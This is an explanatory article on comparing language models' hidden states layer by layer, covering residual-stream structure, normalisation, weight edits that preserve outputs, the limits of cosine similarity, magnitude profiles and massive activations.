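# Comparing the hidden states of different language models layer by layer

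## Hidden states, layers and the ways two models can be compared

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network turns each input token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers rewrites that vector step by step until the network can compute a prediction from it. A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token at one depth in the stack. Researchers compare hidden states within and between models to learn how processing changes from layer to layer and whether different models process text in similar ways.

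Comparing hidden states also helps researchers who have studied a model that its developer then replaces, as often happens. They will want to know whether the new model has changed internally and whether their findings still hold. Some of those findings rely on linear probes, simple classifiers that read a hidden state and predict some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained such probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which means training the base model on a stronger model's outputs. In the successors, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes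 performed about as well as before. Their AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set.

A probe trained on one checkpoint of a model can lose accuracy after the developers update the model, according to *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). Using a probe on an unrelated model requires a translation between the two models' hidden states. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a learned linear map to transfer such tools across 110 ordered pairs of models. They found that success depended on whether the map's training prompts covered the kind of text the tool works on.

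*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns the intermediate layers. It notes that similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations, so comparing the two models' answers would not establish whether their hidden states are similar.

### One token's way through the network

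Most of the models in this literature are decoder-only transformers: they predict each token from the tokens before it. The model first looks the token up in an embedding table, which gives a vector $h_0$ of fixed width $d$. This vector then passes through $L$ layers. A layer here means one decoder block, made of an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron). In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ computes

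$$a_l = \mathrm{SelfAttention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and it is the only step at which information moves between tokens. The MLP works on each token separately. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each reads a normalised copy, computes something, and adds the result to the original. The running vector that collects these additions is the residual stream, and after the last layer it equals the embedding plus everything the sublayers have added:

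$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The model normalises $h_L$ once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which are the model's prediction.

The name "pre-norm" for this design comes from the position of Norm, before each sublayer. Two versions of it are common. LayerNorm takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the vector's own $d$ coordinates and computes

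$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \alpha \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are vectors that the model learns in training and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, which the LLaMA models use, leaves out the mean and the shift:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \alpha \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Before the learned scaling, both operations return a vector of length $\sqrt d$ regardless of the input's length; at a width of 4,096, that is 64. A sublayer therefore receives the direction of the residual stream but almost no information about its length, which matters greatly for any comparison of lengths.

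The two versions differ less in practice than in their formulas. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), as Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) show in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. In six of the seven models they measured, all except GPT-2 XL, the hidden states were already nearly perpendicular to that direction, so subtracting the mean changed them very little.

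Some recent models do not fit the four equations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model series with hyper-connections, which carry several residual streams side by side. Each sublayer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to all of them with different weights. Several other large models have adopted a simplified variant, according to *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Kimi-K3, a 93-layer model from July 2026, has a different addition that lets its layers read the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

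In models with several residual streams per token, "the hidden state after layer 20" is ambiguous, because an analyst has to pick one stream or combine them. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams per token. The streams start out identical, but from layer 1 onward their average cosine similarity is only 0.404. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores their lengths. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most existing techniques assume a single stream. Much of the evidence comes from the LLaMA and Qwen 2.5 models, which do have a single stream.

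### What a comparison has to fix

Even with a single stream, "comparing the hidden states of two models" can mean several things, depending partly on the measuring point, the exact place in the network where the analyst reads the vector. Measuring points in the equations include the residual stream after a layer ($h_{l+1}$), the output of attention alone ($a_l$) and the output of the MLP alone ($m_l$). Attention also has an internal measuring point. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which produces a short vector, and the sublayer joins these vectors end to end. The analyst can read the joined vector at this point, before the sublayer multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. The vector is different after the projection, which mixes the heads and puts the result into the coordinates of the residual stream.

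Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, read the residual stream at the end of each layer. Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs*, compared LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 as the language component of a system that answers questions about images. They recorded the vector after self-attention in each of 32 layers. That vector holds only what attention computed in that layer, not the sum accumulated in the residual stream. Whether they recorded it before or after the output projection cannot be determined from its width, which is 4,096 in both places in these models.

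The choice of measuring point can reverse the result of a comparison. Gupta and colleagues measured the average length of hidden states over a million tokens of Wikipedia text. In the residual stream, the average was 44.3 for Llama-2-7B and 12.1 for Llama-3-8B. Just after the first normalisation in each layer, Llama-3-8B had the longer vectors, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.2 for Llama-2-7B.

A text of fifty tokens produces fifty hidden states at every measuring point, but most comparisons use one vector per text. Many studies take the last token's vector, because only that token can draw on the whole text. The main alternatives are mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all tokens, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry,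 whereas taking the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. In that study's tests, the last token worked best for detecting environmental themes in text, and max pooling worked best for social and governance themes.

Other results are similar but do not fully agree. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports, from informal trials, that the last token gives much the same patterns as averaging but a weaker signal. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that, for descriptions of colours, mean and max pooling behaved alike across model families, while last-token results could be unstable and vary from model to model. This instability matters most when comparing models, because an effect of the token choice could be mistaken for a difference between them. *PoolBench* (2026) evaluates 19 ways of pooling,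 including one that averages over only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

Two problems arise only when the hidden states come from different models. First, model families split text into tokens differently, so the twelfth token in one model may have no counterpart in the other. Using one vector per text avoids this. Second, Horawalavithana and colleagues took their vectors at the answer token, which each model generates itself, so when one model answers "yes" and the other "no", the two vectors may belong to different words.

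Similarity scores depend on the set of texts as much as on the token. Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained further to follow instructions. On ordinary web text, the two models matched closely at corresponding layers throughout. On prompts that test instruction-following, the later layers were much less alike. Each score therefore applies only to a particular pair of models and set of texts. A comparison using only web text would have missed the change that the extra training was meant to produce.

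Last, the analyst has to decide which layers to pair. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so matching layer 20 with layer 20 makes little sense. Analysts usually match layers by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 21 of 42 both have a relative depth of 0.5. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), for example, examines every model at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its depth.

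Relative depth is a rough guide to which layers correspond. In Wolfram and Schein's opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of the ten texts nearest to a given text, although their relative depths are 0.31 and 0.48. An alternative is to score every pair of layers and keep the best, but these two models have 1,344 pairs, so the highest score will be partly due to luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore prescribes a separate correction for the maximum score over many layer pairs.

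### Three kinds of comparison

A study can reduce each layer to one number and plot that number against depth. If the number is the average length of the vectors at one measuring point, the curve is called a magnitude profile. The number can also be the layer's relative contribution, which is the length of what the layer adds to the residual stream divided by the length of the stream it adds to. A profile shows how one property changes from the first layer to the last, and analysts often place the profiles of two models side by side.

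Comparing layers within a single model, by contrast, measures how much the representation changes direction from one layer to another. The usual score is the cosine similarity between the same token's vectors at neighbouring layers. This makes sense in the residual stream because all layers share its coordinates. Layer 12, for example, adds its output to the vector it receives from layer 11. Attention outputs taken before the output projection don't share coordinates across layers, since their coordinates are specific to each layer's heads.

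Comparing each layer of one model with each layer of another shows which layers, if any, represent the same texts in a similar way. The result is an affinity matrix, a table of similarity scores with one model's layers as rows and the other's as columns. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it has 32 rows and 42 columns.

Cosine similarity is not a suitable score for that table. It is undefined for vectors with different numbers of coordinates, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 numbers per token while Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. It can be calculated between the 7B versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 and the 8B version of LLaMA-3.1, which all have a width of 4,096, but the result means very little. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in it makes coordinate 17 of one model correspond to coordinate 17 of another. For this reason, as Klabunde and colleagues note, researchers generally treat the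 numbering of neurons as arbitrary.

Two models can organise texts in the same way even when the cosine between their hidden states is zero. Suppose model A, with a width of two, represents a text about cats as (1, 0) and a text about taxes as (0, 1), while model B does the same with its coordinates swapped. The cosine between the models is 0 for each text, as if the vectors had nothing in common. Yet both models place the two texts the same distance apart, and the next layer could compute exactly the same thing from either model's vectors if its weights were swapped to match. The problem gets worse at realistic widths, because the cosine of two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Two independently trained models can therefore score close to zero whether or not they organise texts alike.

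Models that start from the same weights are an exception, because they keep the same coordinates. Tsatsos could therefore compare their vectors directly. For the same prompt, the distilled models' hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of their base models, while checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning stayed at 0.9998 or higher.

If two models have no common ancestor, researchers can learn a translation from one model's coordinates to the other's. Armstrong and colleagues did this, and Csordás and colleagues did it between every layer of a small Qwen 2.5 model and every layer of a larger one. Researchers can also compare relations between texts without translating the coordinates. They compute how near every text lies to every other text in each model, then check whether the two sets of relations agree. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), centered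 kernel alignment (CKA) and mutual k-NN all use this approach. With 2,048 texts, each model yields a table of 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, whether its vectors hold 3,584 numbers or 4,096.

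## Changes to hidden states that leave a model's output the same

An engineer can edit a model's weights so that its hidden states change at every layer while its prediction for every text stays the same. If a measure's value changes under such an edit, it can show a difference between two models that behave identically. A measure's invariances are the changes to the hidden states that, by design, don't affect its value. Four edits, two to the residual stream and two inside the attention heads, show which invariances a comparison between models needs.

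### Rescaling the residual stream

The simplest change multiplies everything that enters the residual stream by a positive constant $c$: the embedding table, the output matrix of each attention sublayer, the last matrix of each MLP, and any biases added to the outputs of these matrices. The stream starts at $c\,h_0$ instead of $h_0$. The first attention sublayer receives a normalised copy, and normalisation removes the factor because the root mean square of $cx$ is $c$ times the root mean square of $x$. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) bases its invariance analysis on this property. The input to attention is therefore unchanged, but the scaled output matrix turns the sublayer's original output $a_0$ into $c\,a_0$, and the stream becomes $c(h_0 + a_0)$. The same happens at every later sublayer, and the final normalisation removes $c$ before the model computes its logits.

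RMSNorm without its learned gains returns (0.85, 1.13) for both (3, 4) and (30, 40). It divides each vector by its root mean square, which is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$ for the first and 35.4 for the second.

The two results differ slightly because implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the mean of the squares. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the difference is less than one part in a million. The constant matters for much smaller vectors, such as (0.003, 0.004), which is normalised to (0.63, 0.84). Multiplying $\epsilon$ by $c^2$ as well would make the edit exact. Some models also reuse the embedding table as their output matrix. In those models, the engineer has to divide the gains of the final normalisation by $c$ to keep the scores unchanged.

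The factor has to be the same throughout the network. If only layer 12 doubled its output, the stream would become $h + 2a$ instead of $2(h + a)$. These two vectors generally point in different directions, so later layers would receive different inputs.

### Rotating the residual stream

The second edit multiplies every vector in the stream by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning one with $Q^\top Q = I$. This rotates or reflects the vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Renumbering the coordinates is a special case.

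RMSNorm without gains only divides a vector by a multiple of its length, so rotating before or after it gives the same result. The gains $\alpha$ get in the way because they multiply each coordinate by a different number. The engineer first folds them into the matrix that reads the normalised vector, replacing $W_{\text{read}}$ with $W_{\text{read}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)$ and setting the gains to 1. The rotation then takes two replacements:

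$$W_{\text{write}} \rightarrow Q\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha) \rightarrow W_{\text{read}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\,Q^\top$$

The embeddings and any output biases also rotate by $Q$, and the final output matrix counts as a reading matrix. Whenever a sublayer reads the stream, $Q^\top$ cancels $Q$. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the edited network is equivalent to the original. *QuaRot* (2024) applies this result by rotating models so that they can run with 4-bit numbers.

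Folding the gains would change a published measurement. Gupta and colleagues found that vectors just after normalisation are longer in Llama-3-8B than in Llama-2-7B. This difference comes entirely from the gains. Folding them would make the vectors equally long in both models without changing either model's predictions.

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that LayerNorm needs an extra step because its mean subtraction treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. Ashkboos and colleagues subtract the mean in advance, from the embeddings and from the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. LayerNorm then works like RMSNorm because there is no mean left to remove. LayerNorm's learned shift is absorbed into the biases of the next sublayer.

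This preparation can change lengths and angles because it removes a component of the stream that never affected the predictions. An analyst should therefore centre the hidden states of a LayerNorm model before comparing them, though the effect would be small in most of the models that Gupta and colleagues measured.

The embeddings, all layers and the output head must share the same rotation matrix, as *ARO* (2026) states explicitly. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block so that they could delete the least important coordinates there. Editing the existing weights could not achieve this, so they had to insert an additional matrix into the path that carries the stream past each block.

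Independently trained models seem to differ by something close to a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) fitted the best rotation between the residual streams of nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds. The fitted matrices were on average 31.99 from the identity matrix, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would be about 32.00 away, so the models had no more of a shared coordinate system than chance would produce. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) aligned independently trained GPT-2 models using one global rotation and a matching of MLP neurons and attention heads. Moving in a straight line from one aligned model's weights to the other's then raised the prediction error only a little.

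Rotated copies of a finished model are equivalent, but training depends on the coordinate system. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, notes that the stream has no preferred axes before training, but that some coordinates develop unusual statistics in trained models. The optimiser is one possible reason. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard optimiser is equivariant to such changes of coordinates, so two equivalent copies can stop being equivalent if training continues.

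### Rescaling the values inside a head

The remaining edits leave the residual stream alone and change only vectors inside attention. Let $x_t$ be the normalised hidden state of token $t$, and $p_{i,t}$ the weight that head $i$ gives to that token. The head applies its value matrix $W_{V,i}$ to each token and takes the weighted sum, and its output matrix $W_{O,i}$ turns the result into a contribution to the stream:

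$$z_i = \sum_t p_{i,t}\,W_{V,i}\,x_t, \qquad a = \sum_i W_{O,i}\,z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the head's output before the output projection. Multiplying $W_{V,i}$ by $c$ and $W_{O,i}$ by $1/c$ changes $z_i$ to $c\,z_i$ but leaves $a$ unchanged. The two factors cancel without any normalisation, so $\epsilon$ has no effect. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, therefore classes this edit as exact and rescaling of the residual stream as approximate.

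Every head in every layer can have its own $c$. Suppose the joined head outputs have an average length of 5 in three successive layers. With factors of 1, 10 and 0.1, the lengths become 5, 50 and 0.5, but the model still predicts the same tokens. Rescaling could produce any pattern of lengths across layers. Kim describes similar rescaling inside the MLPs of Llama-style models, where each internal channel can have its own factor.

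Training narrows the range of factors found in practice. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours the $c$ that gives the two matrices the same overall size, because this minimises the penalty for a given product. When Kim examined eight public checkpoints, balancing their paired projection matrices took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. Profiles of head outputs from real models are therefore unlikely to be greatly distorted, but part of their shape may reflect the training settings instead of what the heads compute.

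Kim also shows what can go wrong when an analyst relies on a quantity that depends on such factors. The experiment compared two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions but had differently scaled query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights. A standard procedure ranked the heads in each version by the size of their gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's error is to each weight, and removed 22 heads from each. Four of the choices differed. After pruning, one version scored 94.84 per cent on the validation set and the other 50.92 per cent.

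### Reordering heads and rotating their values

Attention sums its heads' contributions, so their order doesn't affect the result. Moving a head and all its matrices to another position moves its block of numbers in the joined vector but leaves $a$ unchanged.

Within a head, the engineer can also rotate the values. Replacing $W_{V,i}$ with $R\,W_{V,i}$ and $W_{O,i}$ with $W_{O,i}R^\top$ turns $z_i$ into $R z_i$, and the output matrix undoes the rotation. Each layer can have a different $R$. For example, a model with one head of width two in each layer might have $z = (1, 0)$ for some token in both layer 5 and layer 6, so the cosine between them is 1. Rotating layer 6's values by 90 degrees changes its $z$ to $(0, 1)$ and the cosine to 0, while a 180-degree rotation makes the cosine −1.

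*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond rotations and allows any invertible matrix to be applied to a head's values, as long as its inverse is applied on the output side. The paper cites a theorem that, apart from exceptional weights, reordering heads and applying invertible maps within them are the only changes that preserve the output of basic multi-head attention. Rotary position encoding, which most current models use to represent word order, restricts the maps that can be applied to queries and keys, but not to values.

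Mixing coordinates from different heads changes the model's output. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports a test of all 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates of two heads of width four. Only the 1,152 that kept each head's coordinates together preserved the output.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one value head. Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *GaugeQuant* that all heads in such a group must share the same rotation and the same scaling factor. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 value heads therefore has 8 free choices of each instead of 32. Reordering must keep each query head with its value head. These restrictions apply separately in each layer, so they don't make head outputs comparable across layers.

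### Which measurements survive

The table shows the effect of each edit, assuming the analyst has centred the hidden states of any LayerNorm model. The last column covers rotations but not general invertible maps.

| Measurement | Rescale the stream | Rotate the stream | Rescale head values | Reorder heads or rotate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream | multiplied by $c$ | same | same | same |
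| Shape of the stream's magnitude profile | same | same | same | same |
| Cosine between layers of the stream | same | same | same | same |
| Relative contribution of attention or MLP | same | same | same | same |
| One coordinate of the stream | multiplied by $c$ | changes | same | same |
| Length of head outputs before projection | same | same | changes | same |
| Shape of the head outputs' profile | same | same | changes | same |
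| Cosine between layers of head outputs | same | same | changes if heads have different factors | changes |

The absolute length of the residual stream is therefore arbitrary. Multiplying Llama-3-8B's stream by about 3.7 would give it the same average length as Llama-2-7B's without changing any predictions. This scaling would not change the stream's relative growth in length from layer to layer or the angle between successive layers, so these are not arbitrary in the same way.

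For head outputs before the output projection, both the profile's shape and the cosine between layers can change without affecting the model's output. The uncertain measuring point in the LLaMA comparison by Horawalavithana and colleagues therefore matters. After the projection, attention outputs, like the stream itself, can change only by a common factor and a common rotation if the model's output is to stay the same.

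### Whether cosine similarity is well defined

Cosine similarity can be arbitrary even between two vectors from the same place in the same model. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Stretching one coordinate of every user vector and shrinking the same coordinate of every item vector by the same factor leaves every dot product unchanged. Under one of the two training objectives they examined, this rescaling also leaves the training loss unchanged, but it changes the cosines between items. In an extreme case, the cosine between any two different items was zero.

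For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. An attention head's value matrix can triple this coordinate and its output matrix can divide it by three, which leaves the model's output the same. So even the cosine between a head's outputs for two texts is arbitrary if it is measured before the output projection.

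Steck and colleagues proved their result only for linear models, though they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. In a transformer's residual stream, normalisation prevents the weights from compensating for this kind of stretching. Stretching one coordinate changes each vector's length by a factor that depends on the vector's direction, and a fixed weight matrix cannot undo a factor that varies from vector to vector. In a reply to Steck and colleagues, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) similarly argues that normalising vectors removes the ambiguity only if it is done during training. A pre-norm transformer normalises the stream before every sublayer, including during training, so cosines within its stream are well defined.

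### Too few invariances and too many

Bouhsine suggests choosing a measure that is invariant to at least the changes that leave the training objective the same. A measure that compares models' residual streams must therefore be invariant to rotation and overall scale. Otherwise, a model and its own rotated copy could appear unrelated. Comparing head outputs before the projection would require a measure that is also invariant to every invertible map within a head. Comparing attention outputs after the projection is simpler, because the projection cancels those maps.

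A measure that ignores all invertible maps would miss real differences between models. Suppose model A represents texts about cats, dogs and taxes as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so all three are equally far apart. Model B represents them as (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so cats are ten times closer to dogs than to taxes. An invertible matrix turns the first set into the second, so the measure would score the models as identical.

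The problem grows with width. If there are no more texts than coordinates and each model's vectors are linearly independent, some invertible matrix always maps one model's vectors onto the other's. With 2,048 texts and a width of 4,096, even random vectors would almost certainly match a real model's perfectly.

Allowing only rotations avoids this failure but can still hide differences in how models compute. McCann trained five small transformers to process sequences of brackets, giving all of them the same input and output weights. A sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few learned directions) trained on the first model's states did worse on the other models than always guessing the average state, but after a fitted rotation it explained 97.6 to 99.0 per cent of the variance. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states scored 94 to 98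 per cent, so matching means and covariances is enough to produce much of that agreement. When McCann aligned the models' weights and disabled one component at a time, the effects in the first model correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69.

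## The size of hidden states across depth

In the residual stream, the value of a magnitude profile at depth $l$ is the average length of the hidden states of $N$ tokens:

$$M(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert h_{l,t}\rVert$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Csordás and colleagues calculate relative contributions for the whole layer, for attention and for the MLP:

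$$\frac{\lVert a_l+m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\lVert a_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\lVert m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l+a_l\rVert}$$

Because the stream's overall scale is arbitrary, only the shape of a profile is informative, not its height.

### Why the residual stream gets longer

If a sublayer adds a vector $u$ to a stream $h$ at an angle $\theta$, the new length follows from

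$$\lVert h+u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2 + 2\,\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\theta$$

A perpendicular addition always lengthens the stream. For example, adding a vector of length 3 at right angles to one of length 4 gives a vector of length 5. The stream gets shorter only if $\cos\theta$ is below $-\lVert u\rVert / (2\lVert h\rVert)$, so the longer the addition is relative to the stream, the more directly it must point against it.

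In an untrained pre-norm model, every sublayer receives an input of the same length, so all outputs have about the same expected length. If each output has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything before it, the stream has length 10 after 100 additions. The next addition has a relative contribution of 0.1 and turns the stream by less than 6 degrees, whereas the second addition turned it by 45 degrees. Later layers therefore start training with less influence on the stream's direction. As Csordás and colleagues point out, a model can compensate by learning larger weights in its later layers, but weight decay works against this.

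### Exponential growth in GPT2-XL

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the outputs of attention and the MLP grow roughly in step with the residual stream, although attention falls behind from about layer 30. Between layers 5 and 41, the stream grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, which compounds to $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$ times its length at layer 5. Outputs of constant length could not sustain that rate, because each would be a smaller fraction of the stream than the one before. The outputs must also point partly along the stream, since perpendicular outputs of the same lengths would produce far less growth.

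Growth follows different patterns in other open models from that period. It is faster than exponential in the smallest GPT-2 models. Most of the others have long stretches of exponential growth, but in some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream gets shorter at some layers.

The first token is an exception even within GPT2-XL. It is a special marker whose vector grows extremely fast in the first few layers and then stops following the growth of the other tokens' vectors. The marker can attend only to itself, so its hidden states are the same for every text. Later layers can therefore learn exactly what to subtract from it, which they can't do for ordinary tokens.

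The exponential growth has two candidate explanations. Later layers could have larger weights. Alternatively, some property of the normalised vectors, such as the number of features they contain, could increase with depth and make the sublayers' outputs longer. Normalisation would not remove such a property, because two vectors of equal length can contain different numbers of features.

The evidence favours larger weights as the explanation for the growth in attention output. The product of a head's value and output matrices determines how much the head can stretch its input, and this product grows in size across the layers at about the same rate as the attention output. However, the match isn't complete. Passing a random vector through all 25 heads of a layer and summing the results gives a vector about five times longer than the real attention output.

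Feeding the MLPs random vectors of fixed length also tests whether the growth depends on some property of the stream. The outputs grow at the real rate, but only in layers 30 to 43, and they are much longer than the real ones because random inputs activate about four times as many MLP neurons. The weights are therefore responsible for at least part of the growth, but how they produce it in the MLPs is unclear, because none of the individual MLP weight matrices grows at the expected rate.

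Growth may be useful because normalisation makes deletion difficult. To remove a vector $v$ from the stream, a layer has to add $-v$, but its normalised input doesn't show how long $v$ is in the stream. Writing new information at a larger scale is easier and makes the old information relatively small. The shrinking streams in some EleutherAI models suggest that deletion is still possible, perhaps because those models can predict the length that normalisation removes.

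### Relative contributions in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

Csordás and colleagues measured lengths and contributions in Llama 3.1 70B on ten random grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The stream's length grows rapidly with depth, while the lengths of the sublayers' outputs grow more slowly. Relative contributions are fairly steady in the first half of the network, drop sharply near the middle and rise again in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention. It also occurs in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1.

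The direction of the additions changes at about the same depth. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between each layer's addition and the stream it adds to. The similarity is close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and tends to be negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive near the middle. They interpret negative values as a sign that the layer is erasing features, positive values as a sign that it is strengthening existing ones, and values near zero as a sign that it is writing new ones.

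This interpretation has limits, which they acknowledge. A layer that erases one feature and writes another can have the same cosine as a layer that only erases. Models probably also store many features in overlapping directions, so one cosine can't show what happens to each one. The stream can also get longer when the cosine is negative. With a relative contribution of 0.4 and a cosine of −0.1, the formula above gives a new length of $\sqrt{1+0.16-0.08} \approx 1.04$ times the old one. With a cosine of +0.1, it would be about 1.11 times the old one.

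The Qwen 3 models have a similar pattern of cosines, but their later layers keep contributing more steadily than Llama's, especially in the 14B model. Unlike the others, Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers, and its early layers matter less than its late ones. A drop near the middle is therefore typical of Llama 3.1 and not a general property of pre-norm models. The measurements also cover only ten problems of a single kind, so the drop may occur at a different depth for other types of text.

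A layer can be important even if its relative contribution is small. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on what the following layers added to the hidden state or on predictions for later tokens. But it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

### Massive activations

A few coordinates can account for almost all of a hidden state's length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition, under which a coordinate is a massive activation if its absolute value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in that hidden state. Smaller models have the same pattern at lower values, so the fixed threshold of 100 doesn't suit them.

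Usually fewer than ten coordinates of a hidden state have massive activations, according to Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. These activations occupy fixed positions in the vector and occur mostly at the first token, a full stop or a line break. Their values hardly depend on the text. They appear in an early layer, stay roughly constant through the middle of the network and shrink near the end.

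*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the large values in the first token's hidden state to one layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before this layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. In layer 7, the learned gains of the normalisation before the MLP amplify the first token more than the rest, and the MLP then enlarges it much further. The residual stream carries the enlarged vector to later layers. When the researchers removed this MLP, large values still appeared but faded in deeper layers. When they removed only the normalisation before it, the large values lasted but were much smaller.

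A single coordinate of the MLP's input can trigger massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose second layer creates these activations. In one of their examples, coordinate 894 of the first token had a value of 8.8 at the MLP's input, and every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. Massive activations in this model can reach about 400.

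The jump is possible because MLPs in these models multiply two projections of the same input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If one input coordinate $x$ is large, both factors grow in proportion to it, so the output grows roughly as $x^2$. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, nearly all of this output lies along one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and a few coordinates account for most of that column's norm.

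Mao and colleagues checked this with random input vectors that each contained a few large values. Moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, while moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They also changed coordinate 894 directly while the model processed ten ordinary sentences. Normally, the first token received 89 per cent of the attention in the next layer. Setting the coordinate to −7.5 or below reduced the first token's share to about 46 per cent and eliminated the massive activations.

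The layer that creates them varies more between model families than with size. Shi and colleagues found it at layer 2 in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 5 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and layer 7 in the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the normalisation's output vector for the affected token keeps getting longer after that layer, whereas in Qwen3 it is longest at that layer.

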